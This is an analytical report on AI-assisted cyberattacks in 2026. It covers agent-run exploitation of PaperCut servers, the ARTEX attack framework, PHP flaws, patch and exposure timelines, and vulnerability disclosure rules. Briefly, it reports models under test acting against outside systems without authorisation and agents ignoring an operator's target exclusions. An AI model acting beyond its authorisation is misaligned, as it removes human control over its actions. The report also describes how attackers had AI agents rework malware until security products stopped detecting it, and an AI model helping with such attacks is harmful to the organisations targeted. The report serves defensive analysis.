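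Such scaffolding is now easy to get. Free tools reproduce much of it, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026. The report describes spies, criminals and lone activists who all worked in much the same way. A few of its cases relate to infrastructure. Criminals who had broken into an energy company claimed that they could control the charging current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes, though Anthropic does not confirm this. A Chinese-speaking group targeted about 50 organisations, some of them in energy. Its AI agents searched the software of network appliances for flaws around the clock, and one of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

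Anthropic's cases only partly support its conclusion that sophisticated attacks no longer need sophisticated attackers. Two members of the Chinese-speaking group were undergraduates, but one had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking. Another case involved Russian spies whose work matched that of a group well known to investigators. They had AI agents check whether security products detected their malware and rebuild it until the products no longer did. This ability is worrying, but the people who gained it were not beginners. A better example is a French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, who used Claude to help develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in website software and used it on at least four sites. However, Anthropic can't know what the activist would have managed without Claude.

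Google reported in May 2026 that attackers had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit. In November, according to *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026), Amazon reported that Chinese hackers appeared to have used an AI attack tool called Cairn to find a zero-day while breaking into Asian universities. These cases matter because the attackers reportedly used AI to do more than apply published methods faster, but neither case is known to have involved industrial equipment.

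The NCSC also responded to reports in July 2026 that models under test had acted against outside systems without authorisation, which is a different problem from attackers misusing a model.

### 395 organisations in three days

The fullest record of a large AI-run attack comes from GreyNoise, a company that runs sensors across the internet to attract and study attackers. It had been watching one internet address since early July. On 31 August, an attacker who probably spoke Russian began using that address to attack PaperCut, a program that manages printers in many schools and offices.

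PaperCut's maker had published an advisory about the flaws four days earlier. The attacker's AI agents compared the vulnerable and patched versions, wrote exploits and built a small test network to practise on. Just under four hours after starting, they had control of a real server in Australia, and about two hours later they controlled that victim's entire Windows network. The next morning, hundreds of agents began attacking a prepared list of targets and broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. By the evening of 2 September, they had compromised at least 440 servers at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries.

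The attacker chose the software to attack, responded to the AI's requests for permission to continue, and gave the agents a list of 28 countries to avoid. The agents did not keep to the list. GreyNoise's count by country includes 20 servers in places on it, such as South Africa and Brazil, and the company couldn't explain why.

The agents used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek inside Codex, OpenAI's software for running coding agents. GreyNoise doesn't say which DeepSeek model it was or where it ran. If the attacker ran an open model on their own computers, an account ban like those Anthropic imposes for misuse would have achieved little.

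| How far the attackers got | All servers | At manufacturers, energy companies and utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Broke into the print server | 440 | 13 |
| Collected login details | 280 | 7 |
| Copied secrets stored by Windows or the network | 147 | 3 |
| Took over the whole Windows network | 12 | 0 |

GreyNoise reports that the attacker had not yet followed up on many of the break-ins, so the low number in the last row doesn't mean that the agents failed everywhere else. Where the agents took over a network, they needed between 5 and 144 minutes. Defences worked at some targets, including one where a Cloudflare web firewall kept the attacker out.

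None of the 13 industrial victims is known to have lost control of any machinery. An attacker on a print server is still far from controlling a PLC, but the Monterrey intruder started from a similar position inside the office network.

The PaperCut campaign breached 11 organisations in 26 seconds, but conventional malware such as WannaCry worked at that pace without AI. AI made more of a difference on the first afternoon, when it produced the exploits and the tools to use them at scale, and in the follow-up work inside victims' networks, which varied from one network to the next. Unlike a worm, which can only do what its author foresaw, the agents could repair their own tools, and at one point they found and fixed a bug during the campaign.

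### ARTEX and the attacks of late 2026

Attackers no longer have to build such a system themselves. In July 2026 a developer released ARTEX, a free program for authorised testing of a company's defences. The user types in a goal, and AI agents pursue it using whichever model the user has connected. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that attackers have used it since at least August against banks, governments, hospitals, energy companies and others. Some gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. The attackers mostly used DeepSeek models, which are cheap and seldom refuse requests. The developer withdrew ARTEX in October, but copies are still spreading.

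The FBI considers ARTEX particularly good at finding systems that get little attention, including supplier portals and legacy services. This is the most direct official statement that AI tools are helping attackers find old systems, though it concerns office and web software, not PLCs.

On 30 November, CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reported numerous incidents involving ARTEX and similar tools at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations, but gave no details of any of them. When Greig asked how many federal agencies attackers had breached in this way, a spokesperson declined to answer.

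Firms that help victims of cyberattacks recover told Reuters that they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier, but nobody knows how many involved AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the company Infrawatch has found such tools running on 8,105 computers, some of which presumably belong to legitimate testers.

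The best-known British case is an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions. The department announced on 27 November that some of its online services were disrupted and later confirmed an attack. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled it. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions that this is not a finished forensic finding, and the government has named neither the tools nor the attackers. Payments continued, and the department had found no evidence that it had lost customers' data. The DWP has long run legacy computer systems, but no official has said that the attackers got in through them.

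An attack on French supermarkets in October clearly involved old equipment, but there is no evidence that it involved AI. Attackers took control of the refrigeration systems in about 700 shops and heated the cabinets to as much as 50°C for around six hours, and one chain reported losing tens of millions of euros in a day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *French cybersecurity authority warns attack may be ongoing* (2026). One manufacturer, Danfoss, said most of its affected systems were older products that no longer received updates. Rediff News' *Cyberattacks result in food spoilage across European supermarkets* reported at the time that it was unclear whether AI was involved. A month later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Iran had used "a Chinese model". He offered no evidence, and Chinese state media denied it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine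 Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026). His government was campaigning against Chinese models at the time, so his statement deserves little weight until someone publishes evidence for it.

### Old techniques in new hands

People who have studied these cases disagree about how much has changed. After Monterrey, Dragos concluded that current models "do not provide novel ICS or OT-specific capabilities" (ICS stands for industrial control systems and OT for operational technology). It found that AI had sped up known techniques and made OT easier to notice for intruders already in the office network. Dragos had not seen attackers use AI that could break into and disrupt a plant by itself, and it complained that some of the public discussion spreads fear and hype. Arete, another security company, similarly concluded from an AI-assisted campaign against FortiGate devices that AI helps attackers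 work at scale but doesn't replace technical skill.

The five agencies that issued the Siemens warning sound much more alarmed, writing that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop working scripts and tools for attacks on industrial systems.

Dragos asks whether the AI did anything to industrial equipment that skilled attackers couldn't already do, while the agencies ask how many people can now do it and how quickly. Dragos itself observes that attackers will need less knowledge of OT as models get better at interpreting industrial software, and that Claude supplied this knowledge in Monterrey. CISA, which co-signed the Siemens advisory, evidently sees no contradiction between the two positions, since it wrote in November that AI attack tools increase the speed and number of attacks without changing the techniques or vulnerabilities that attackers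 use.

Novelty is also a poor measure of danger. The PLCBench agents sent only ordinary commands, so Dragos could truthfully say they used no new industrial technique, yet most past intruders would not have known how to do what the agents did. Dragos was describing what attackers had done by early 2026, and later laboratory results suggest that models can do more with industrial equipment than attackers have so far used them to do.

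The two readings lead to different priorities. If the techniques are the same, the old defences still work, as the password did in Monterrey and the web firewall did in the PaperCut campaign. If attacks are becoming easy to carry out, many more organisations need those defences. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that agents make it practical to study even an obscure organisation's forgotten systems in detail. He recommends removing every connection and feature that people don't need for their work.

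For now these tools produce a lot of detectable activity, which fits Irregular's finding that models have improved little at evading detection. British and Irish authorities suggest planting decoys that only an intruder would touch. But Roth points out that an alert may arrive in seconds while the decision to shut down a production system takes an hour.

Britain's NCSC thinks attackers will probably use AI by 2028 to exploit known vulnerabilities in legacy technology across critical infrastructure at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. The forecast implies that the NCSC had not yet seen such attacks at scale. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that Richard Horne, who heads the agency, blames "years of technical debt" (repairs and upgrades that organisations have put off) more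 than AI for the weaknesses.

### Why the cases are hard to weigh

Almost everyone who publishes a case sells something related to it. Dragos, which sells monitoring for control networks, concludes that firewalls and patches are no longer enough and that plants need to monitor those networks. When SC Media asked for reactions to the Siemens advisory, an executive at Illumio, whose products limit how far an intruder can spread, said that the government should help utilities contain breaches. Both recommendations may well be right. Anthropic's reports are harder to classify, since they show that criminals misuse its product but also advertise its ability to catch them. Victims also have a motive to blame AI, because that is less embarrassing than admitting that they never changed a factory password.

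The evidence also depends heavily on where attackers left traces. Anthropic can read what people ask Claude to do, but it can't see what they ask a DeepSeek model. Gambit and GreyNoise learned so much because they obtained records from the attackers' side. If an attacker runs an open model on a private computer and deletes the records, investigators have only the resulting scripts and must guess from the style whether a person or an AI wrote them. CERT Polska had to make this guess about the file-destroying script in Poland. The published cases are therefore likely to include too many careless attackers and too few capable ones. Investigators may also mistake tidy, heavily commented code written by a person for the work of AI.

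Anthropic tries to measure "uplift", meaning how much more harm an attacker did with AI than the same attacker would have done without it. Nobody can rerun a real attack without the AI, so the harm without it is always an estimate. Dragos's figure of days or weeks for the tools in Monterrey is also an estimate. Even Forescout's researchers, who did the work themselves and knew their own abilities, couldn't say whether AI had saved them any time.

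The July 2026 attacks on American water systems left some places without water pressure, and nobody has reported any use of AI in them. In the attacks that year where AI use is well established, the attackers stole data and took over computers, but no investigator has reported a physical effect on machinery. The people who wanted to damage equipment may have found enough exposed PLCs to manage without AI, or they may have used AI without anyone finding the traces.

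A controlled trial would avoid some of these problems. Researchers could give two groups of people with little hacking experience the same simulated utility to attack, let only one group use a current AI model, and compare how far each group got towards the pumps.

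## Measurements of how fast flaws are found, fixed and exploited

The PaperCut attacker began four days after the software's maker published its advisory and broke into a first server within hours. An office that had installed the fix by then kept the attacker out, but one that was waiting for its monthly maintenance did not. AI can therefore make an old system more dangerous by speeding up the exploit while the system is still repaired on the same schedule.

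### Four intervals

Time to patch release runs from the day someone reports a flaw to the maker until the maker publishes a fix. Time to installation runs from the fix's publication until a particular owner installs it. Time to first exploitation runs from the flaw's publication until the first attack that uses it, and is negative if the attack comes first. The exposure window opens when an exploit exists and closes when the owner patches the system or blocks access to it. An owner who does either before an exploit exists has no exposure window.

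| Interval | How researchers measure it | What distorts the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Time to patch release | Records kept by finders and makers | Averages leave out flaws that are still unpatched, and some makers fix flaws silently |
| Time to installation | Scans inside customers' networks, or version numbers visible from the internet | Customers who pay for scans are better organised than most, and many servers hide their version |
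| Time to first exploitation | Decoy servers and investigations of breaches | Decoys record attempts, which may not work on real systems, and miss attackers who pick their targets carefully |
| Exposure window | Calculation from the other dates | An exploit may exist long before anyone sees it in use |

The first distortion in the table can be large. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. By then, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. The average can cover only those 75 quicker fixes, because nobody yet knew how long the other 455 would take.

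### Installation was already slowing down

The best-known figures on patch installation come from Verizon's annual Data Breach Investigations Report. SecurityWeek (2026) reports that the median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43 in the 2026 edition. The figures cover flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which lists flaws that attackers are known to have used. Organisations fully patched only 26% of these flaws, down from 38% a year earlier, and the typical organisation had 50% more of them to patch.

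The 43-day median probably makes the organisations look faster than they were. If they left about three quarters of the flaws open, the median across all the flaws could hardly be 43 days, so the figure presumably covers only the flaws they finished fixing. Part of the data also came from Tenable, which sells vulnerability scanning and is unlikely to have small water utilities as customers.

According to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026*, 31% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability. For the first time in the Verizon report's 19 years, more breaches began this way than with stolen passwords.

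Organisations were falling behind on patching before the strongest AI models added to their work, so AI doesn't explain this very well. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) gives the period covered as November 2024 to October 2025, which ended five months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Verizon's researchers also put more weight on organisations' failure to keep up with patching than on attackers' use of AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026).

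### How many flaws attackers use

Most published flaws never lead to an attack. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 93,450 CVEs published in 2026 up to early November. The company, which tracks exploitation, has said that attackers ever use only about 1% of published flaws. At that rate, they would eventually use about 900 of this year's flaws, spread over every kind of product.

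Lists of exploited flaws come too late for an owner to know in advance which 900 matter and ignore almost everything else. CISA added the two PHP flaws described below to its catalogue on 26 October, nine days after the first known attempt to use them. The lists also omit attacks that nobody detects, which is a particular problem for equipment that nobody monitors.

The share of flaws that attackers exploit may also be as low as 1% partly because experts had to write each exploit. If so, making exploits easier to write could raise it. There is no sign of this yet among the flaws Anthropic found. VulnCheck credits the company with 442 CVEs and knows of attacks using two of them, compared with about four at the usual rate. That difference is too small to mean much, and most of these flaws have been public for only a few months.

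### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of websites. On 11 August 2026 the security company Calif reported a flaw to PHP's developers that could let a stranger run code on a web server, and OpenAI independently identified the same cause, according to Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de PHP acaban de hacerse públicos*. The developers released patches on 21 October, 71 days after Calif's report. They had noticed the underlying problem two years earlier but had not considered it urgent, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026).

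CJ Moses, who heads information security at Amazon's cloud business, reports that one of its decoy servers recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before they were disclosed and before patches came out. The attempt came from an address belonging to a commercial anonymisation network. Amazon doesn't know how the attacker had learned of the flaws. Information leaked on 20 October, and a software company published patched packages several hours early the next morning, but both events came too late to explain the first attempt. AI helped researchers find the flaws, but nothing links AI to the attack.

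Attempts to exploit the flaw multiplied after it was disclosed. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* quotes the head of Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, as saying that his company saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and later millions.

Very few of the attempts seem to have worked. Servers shuffle the location of code in memory every time a program starts, and most of the public exploits could not reliably get past this protection, according to an expert in TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026). The security company Sophos reported a successful break-in and then withdrew the report, according to ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update*. Palo Alto Networks also withdrew a claim that attackers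 had used the flaws against a European government. By 30 October there was one documented success. Hackers linked to China had taken over 25 servers in four countries by combining the PHP flaws with another in Linux, according to Entrevue's *PHP Vulnerabilities* (2026). The time to first exploitation was therefore minus four days if an attempt on a decoy counts, and possibly more than a week if only a known break-in counts.

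Censys tracked the patching daily. Owners updated about 4.3 million services on each of the first two days after the release, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026), but the pace then fell sharply. IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell* reports that 346,000 services were updated in the 24 hours before the morning of 26 October, when about 32.4 million services still reported a vulnerable version.

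That total includes about 20 million services running a version that PHP's developers still supported. More than half of these had the fix within five days, far faster than Verizon's 43 days. Another 24 million ran PHP 8.1 or older. The developers published no finished update for these, only source code for three of the old versions, which owners had to build in themselves. The most common PHP version on the internet, used by 6.7 million services, received its last regular update four years ago.

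Censys can only see what a server reports. More than half of all PHP services hide their version. Some Linux distributors patch old versions without changing the version number, so the visible group probably has fewer unpatched services than Censys counted. But the gap between supported and legacy versions is too wide for this to explain fully. Owners of supported versions mostly needed to act on a warning, whereas owners of legacy versions needed to rebuild or replace something.

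### Project Glasswing from discovery to patch

Project Glasswing is a rare case in which AI-found flaws can be followed through each stage of repair, because Anthropic publishes running totals for its searches of open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the first reporting and patching totals in May, and *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) recorded the September totals. The latest totals are on Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

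| Stage | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,500 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Installed by users | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |

Between the first and last dates, Anthropic's models found about 91 possible flaws a day. The company reported 21 a day, and maintainers patched three a day.

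The first delay is human review, which Anthropic calls "the rate limiting step". By November, six outside security companies had reviewed 6,376 of the findings and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. Only 1,862 reports had gone to maintainers by this route, which could leave around 4,000 confirmed flaws not yet written up and sent. Anthropic sent another 3,225 findings straight to maintainers without an outside check.

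The number of patches is low partly because many of the reports are recent and maintainers are customarily allowed 90 days. Timing can't fully explain it, though, because even if all 629 patches fixed flaws reported by 22 May, about 970 of the 1,596 reports made by then would still have no known patch more than five months later. Anthropic may have missed some patches, since some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and some of the reports probably described flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix.

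Critics have used a lower count of fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported only 217, the figure VulnCheck took from Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. Nobody has explained why the ledger and the dashboard disagree. The ledger's count is probably too low, because VulnCheck has also found 442 published CVEs that it credits to Anthropic, and maintainers usually publish a CVE when they have a fix. After the May figures came out, the security writer Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that something about the data looked "fishy" and that the company had released too few details to check it. The ledger has since resolved only part of that complaint.

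VulnCheck's better argument is about the quality of the findings. The ledger lists more than 1,600 as duplicates, up from two in September, so other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. Among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and maintainers 51.3%, according to Garrity. The 94% confirmation rate is also less meaningful than it seems, because it counts real bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers won't fix.

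Companies that search their own code do not need to persuade a volunteer to fix it, and Anthropic expected them to be faster. In three weeks, customers of its Claude Security tool patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities. But CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing's partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) adds that these came from 33 organisations and that about 9,300 patches had been released by October, including patches for flaws Anthropic itself found. That is one patch for every 14 or 15 flaws. One patch can fix several flaws, and most of the flaws were not serious, but even companies with paid engineers seem to find flaws much faster than they fix them.

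None of these numbers covers the installation of patches. Anthropic warns on the dashboard that a released patch may not be widely used. Nobody publishes figures for how long a patched library takes to reach the PLCs that use it.

### Volunteers and the national database

Many of the people who receive these reports maintain software in their spare time. Some told Anthropic in May that they had no capacity left and asked it to send reports more slowly. PHP, which most of the web depends on, has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

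Maintainers spend almost as much time on a wrong report as on a right one. In October Anthropic launched a scanning service for open-source projects that opt in, and the projects have to check its reports themselves. The developers of curl, a data-transfer tool found in a vast number of devices, have published 34 of the service's reports. They judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to judge nine. *Security Stagflation*, from the Center for Internet Security, reports that a backlog of reports forced curl to close its programme of rewards for people who report flaws, and that a larger programme run by the company HackerOne had to close for the same reason.

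Paying someone to help maintainers seems to work. The PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) describes an engineer who scanned PHP projects and spent his time on code that reproduces each finding, while the maintainers judged whether it was a security problem. He had only one bad experience with a maintainer. Such help speeds up sorting, but repairs to the October flaws were slow because the developers had gone back and forth on how to make them without breaking other people's extensions.

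The National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue run by NIST, is also overloaded. NIST adds details to each new CVE, such as a severity score and a list of affected products, which security tools use to tell owners that a flaw affects one of their machines. NIST (2026) says that submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were almost a third higher than in the same quarter of 2025. Its staff processed nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," one of its scientists said, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

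Since 15 April 2026, NIST has routinely analysed only priority flaws. These include flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws and flaws in software that the government defines as critical (The Hacker News, 2026). Other flaws still get an entry but no details, unless someone asks for them by email and NIST has time. NIST also set aside its backlog, which had been growing since early 2024.

This is a sensible way to ration work if only 1% of flaws matter, but it is risky for owners of unusual equipment. A flaw in an uncommon PLC may qualify only after attackers have used it. Until then, the town depends on the manufacturer to issue a notice, and the manufacturer may no longer exist.

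### Industrial equipment

Averages such as Verizon's 43 days don't work for OT, because so many repairs never happen. In US water equipment, 42% of flaws have no fix, so a mean time to installation that included them would be infinite. Reporting the share of flaws without a fix, and a separate waiting time for flaws that have one, is more useful. The second group would include the flaw from January 2018 in 1,200 or so exposed Rockwell controllers, which would greatly increase the average wait.

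Measurements of exploitation are even worse. A decoy server can imitate a website convincingly, but few decoys behave like a working pump station, and investigators of real plants often have no records. Dragos, which sells monitoring for industrial networks, has estimated that fewer than one in ten such networks worldwide are monitored. Dragos benefits from a low estimate, but the larger Polish heat and power plant, where intruders were active on and off for months before the attack in December 2025, was probably not unusual. A small count of exploited OT flaws may therefore reflect poor detection more than a lack of attacks.

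### The wait for an outage

Many plants can only install a patch when the process stops. Suppose the town's water plant has two evenly spaced maintenance outages a year, 182.5 days apart. A patch may come out at any point between them, so the average wait for the next outage is half the interval, or about 91 days. If an exploit appears four days after the patch, the plant is exposed for about 87 days on average.

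The same arithmetic gives the effect of other choices.

| Situation | Average days exposed |
|---|---|
| Two outages a year, exploit after 4 days | 87 |
| Two outages a year, exploit on the first day | 91 |
| One outage a year, exploit after 4 days | 179 |
| Two outages a year, 30 days of testing before the patch is ready to install | 117 |
| Two outages a year, town blocks outside access after 7 days | 3 |
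| Town blocks outside access before the exploit appears | 0 |
| No patch, outside access stays open | No end |

Faster exploits make little difference to the water plant. If AI cuts the time to an exploit from four days to zero, the plant's exposure grows by 5%. The exposure of an office that installs every patch on the fifth day grows fivefold, from one day to five. Faster exploits therefore mostly hurt owners who used to patch quickly enough to avoid most of the exposure.

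The number of flaws matters more to the plant. Suppose that flaws with working exploits turn up at random, on average once a year, and that each exploit again takes four days. The plant then has at least one open, exploitable flaw about 20% of the time. That share rises to 55% at four flaws a year and 78% at ten. The plant and the rates are invented, and a real attacker would also have to notice the plant. Still, the figures suggest why making flaws easier to find could harm plants that keep patching as they do now.

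Uneven spacing also lengthens the wait. With outages 90 and 275 days apart, the average wait rises from 91 days to about 115, because more patches come out during the long gap.

### Closing the window without a patch

Blocking access is the only option in the table that cuts the exposure to a few days. The water plant could unplug the cellular modem or put the connection behind a gateway that requires a password and a second factor. The pumps can keep running during either change, so the plant doesn't have to wait for an outage.

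In October, French public administrations, the Dutch national cyber security centre and the University of Vienna also took websites offline until they could install the PHP patches. This was more disruptive than disconnecting industrial equipment, because a website is useless while nobody can reach it. A pump controller keeps working without outside access, though an employee may have to drive out to check it, so in this one respect old industrial equipment is easier to protect than a modern web server.

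The block doesn't stop an intruder who is already on the office network, and the gateway itself can have flaws, as the FortiGate devices on the ships did. But the town can usually patch a gateway in an evening, and it needs to watch only one device instead of every controller behind it. The flaw behind the gateway remains, so the next contractor who plugs in a modem exposes it again.

### Which steps AI has shortened

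Defenders can also use AI for the steps that follow discovery. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) mentions that many partners have the model write patches and check new software before release. If a developer removes a flaw before release, operators never have to shut down equipment to patch it, and in 10 or 15 years that could improve the equipment in water plants.

The evidence on flaws that already exist is uneven. AI has clearly shortened the search for them. It has also shortened the time attackers need to work out an exploit, as the PaperCut agents showed when they did so by comparing old and patched code. DonanımHaber's *PHP açıklarına yönelik saldırıların günler önce başladığı ortaya çıktı* relays Moses's warning that this step can now take hours or even minutes, whereas less skilled attackers used to wait for someone to publish a working example.

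Patch writing has probably become faster, but nobody has measured by how much. Companies made 2,100 repairs with Claude Security in three weeks, but Anthropic doesn't say how many they would have made without it. There is no sign yet that models can replace people in sorting findings. Anthropic still pays six companies to check the models' findings, maintainers disagree with the model about severity, and curl's developers rejected more than half of the reports they published.

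Writing patches faster also creates more work for the people who install them. One Palo Alto Networks release in the spring contained over five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft expects its own numbers to keep growing. Cloud companies can automate much of the installation, but a town that has to test each patch with its own pumps can't. Verizon's figures suggest that ordinary offices had trouble keeping up even in 2025, when there were fewer patches.

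At the water plant, most of the delay comes from waiting for an outage. If writing a patch takes two weeks, testing it takes 30 days and the next outage is on average 91 days away, the whole process takes 135 days. If AI cut the writing and testing time by nine tenths, the total would still be about 96 days. To reduce it further, the town would need more outages or a spare controller that can take over while staff update the first one, and both cost money.

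AI may help such a plant more with blocking access than with patching. The UK AI Security Institute's agent found a five-step misconfiguration on a cloud platform for less than £150, and a similar agent could search a utility for forgotten modems and factory passwords. A technician can fix either in one visit. No utility seems to have published a trial of this, so it is unclear how many such openings a model would miss, or whether it could search safely on a network where an unexpected message may stop a pump.

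## Disclosure rules and whether finding more flaws makes systems safer

A town can't patch a controller or unplug a modem because of a flaw until somebody tells it the flaw exists. The person who found the flaw usually decides whom to tell and when, and any public warning also reaches attackers. Security researchers have argued for decades about when to disclose flaws. AI has reopened the argument because people now find far more flaws, and many seem to stay secret for less time.

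### Full disclosure and deadlines

Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything immediately, whether or not a fix exists. Many researchers adopted this practice in the 1990s because makers ignored private reports or threatened the people who sent them. They argued that owners can't protect themselves from a flaw they haven't heard of, and that makers work faster when customers are angry. In 2004, Rescorla wrote in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* that he knew of no good data showing that makers work faster under this pressure. There are examples, though, such as the Association of American Railroads, which announced a replacement for its train-brake protocol only after a researcher and CISA threatened to go public.

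One objection to full disclosure is that it helps attackers before anyone can patch. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder avoids this by telling the maker first, but a maker with no deadline can delay indefinitely, so finders began to set deadlines. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and passes them to makers, generally allowed 120 days. In 2022 it shortened this to between 30 and 90 days for flaws that the maker's earlier patch had failed to fix, according to TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative launches new bug disclosure timelines* (2022).

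The best-known deadline is the 90 days set by Project Zero, a Google team that looks for zero-days in widely used products, including Google's own. In the version that Willis (2021) announced, if the maker patched in time, the team held back technical details for 30 days after the patch so that users could install it. Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives the example of a patch on day 47 and publication on day 77. If no patch existed by day 90, the team published anyway, though it could first allow a two-week grace period. Flaws that attackers were already using had a deadline of seven days.

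Project Zero reported in 2022 that makers took 52 days on average to fix the flaws it found, down from about 80 three years earlier. The deadline probably helped, although makers also had other reasons to speed up.

In July 2025 the team started announcing, within about a week of each report, which product had a flaw and when the deadline would expire, while still withholding the technical details. Willis (2025) explains that often the maker of a component has fixed a flaw, but the firms that build the component into their products haven't passed the fix on. Makers of industrial equipment that contains OpenSSL likewise have to pass on OpenSSL's fixes.

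Not everyone trusts Google to make such announcements. Ian McKellar, a reader commenting on Schneier's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), pointed out that Google benefits when it reduces confidence in competitors' products, but also that half of the flaws listed under the new policy were in Google's own products.

### Shorter deadlines in 2026

In November 2026 Project Zero and Anthropic both concluded that 90 days had become too long. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, gives two main reasons. Attackers are now more likely to find the same flaw while the maker works on it, and they can use AI to work out a flaw from its patch almost at once. The second reason also removes the purpose of withholding details for an extra 30 days, since attackers can get them from the patch.

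| Finder | Publishes if there is no patch | Publishes after a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | After 90 days | 30 days after the patch |
| Project Zero since 13 November 2026 | After 90 days (60 from February 2027, 30 from January 2028) | On the same date as without a patch |
| Anthropic, for flaws it reports from January 2027 | After 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others | Full details usually 30 days after the patch |
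| OpenAI, 2025 policy | No fixed deadline | Usually when the maker agrees |

OpenAI's approach is the most lenient towards makers. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) keeps reports private by default, with exceptions for cases such as active attacks or unresponsive makers.

These rules make less difference to the water plant than the dispute over them suggests. Suppose again that the maker patches a PLC on day 14, and the town tests the patch for 30 days and then waits for one of two yearly outages to install it. Under Project Zero's old rule, technical details would be public for an average of 91 days before the town installed the patch. Under the current rule, this falls to 51 days because a maker that patches early now gets a longer wait before the details are published. From 2028 it would be 105 days. But if attackers can work out the flaw from the patch, the plant is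 exposed for an average of 121 days under all three rules.

Makers told Project Zero that suddenly shortening the deadline would expose unfixed flaws to attackers. They also worried that engineers would neglect more serious flaws reported by people who set no deadline, or that makers who couldn't meet the deadline would stop trying. Project Zero is therefore shortening the deadline in stages. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped WannaCry, warned that the policy would put more pressure on defenders and that software maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up", according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*.

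Finders also have to enforce their deadlines, because makers will learn to ignore deadlines that finders routinely let pass. In June 2026 VulnCheck counted ten of Anthropic's findings that had passed the 90-day limit without publication, and 168 more that would reach it within a month. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) acknowledges that some serious findings are overdue and gives their maintainers another 30 days.

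Anthropic makes an exception for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure, and will agree on a timetable with the maker. This is sensible for a PLC maker that needs time to test a patch against industrial processes, but it doesn't help when the maker has gone out of business.

### Flaws that governments keep secret

Intelligence agencies also look for flaws, and they want to use some of them. In the US, officials decide through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process whether to tell the maker about a flaw or keep it secret. The White House published the rules in November 2017. An agency that learns of an unpublished flaw notifies the NSA, which administers the process, and a board from about ten departments and agencies considers the case.

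The board asks how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, and how useful it would be for spying or police work. It also asks how many systems would still be unpatched a year after a fix, which is important for old equipment. The members vote if they can't agree, and each year they reconsider any flaw they decided to keep secret.

The rules have large gaps. An agency can keep a flaw out of the process if it obtained the information under a secrecy agreement, for instance with a foreign partner. The process also excludes weak configurations and devices that have no security features by design, so the board would never discuss a controller that accepts Modbus commands from anyone.

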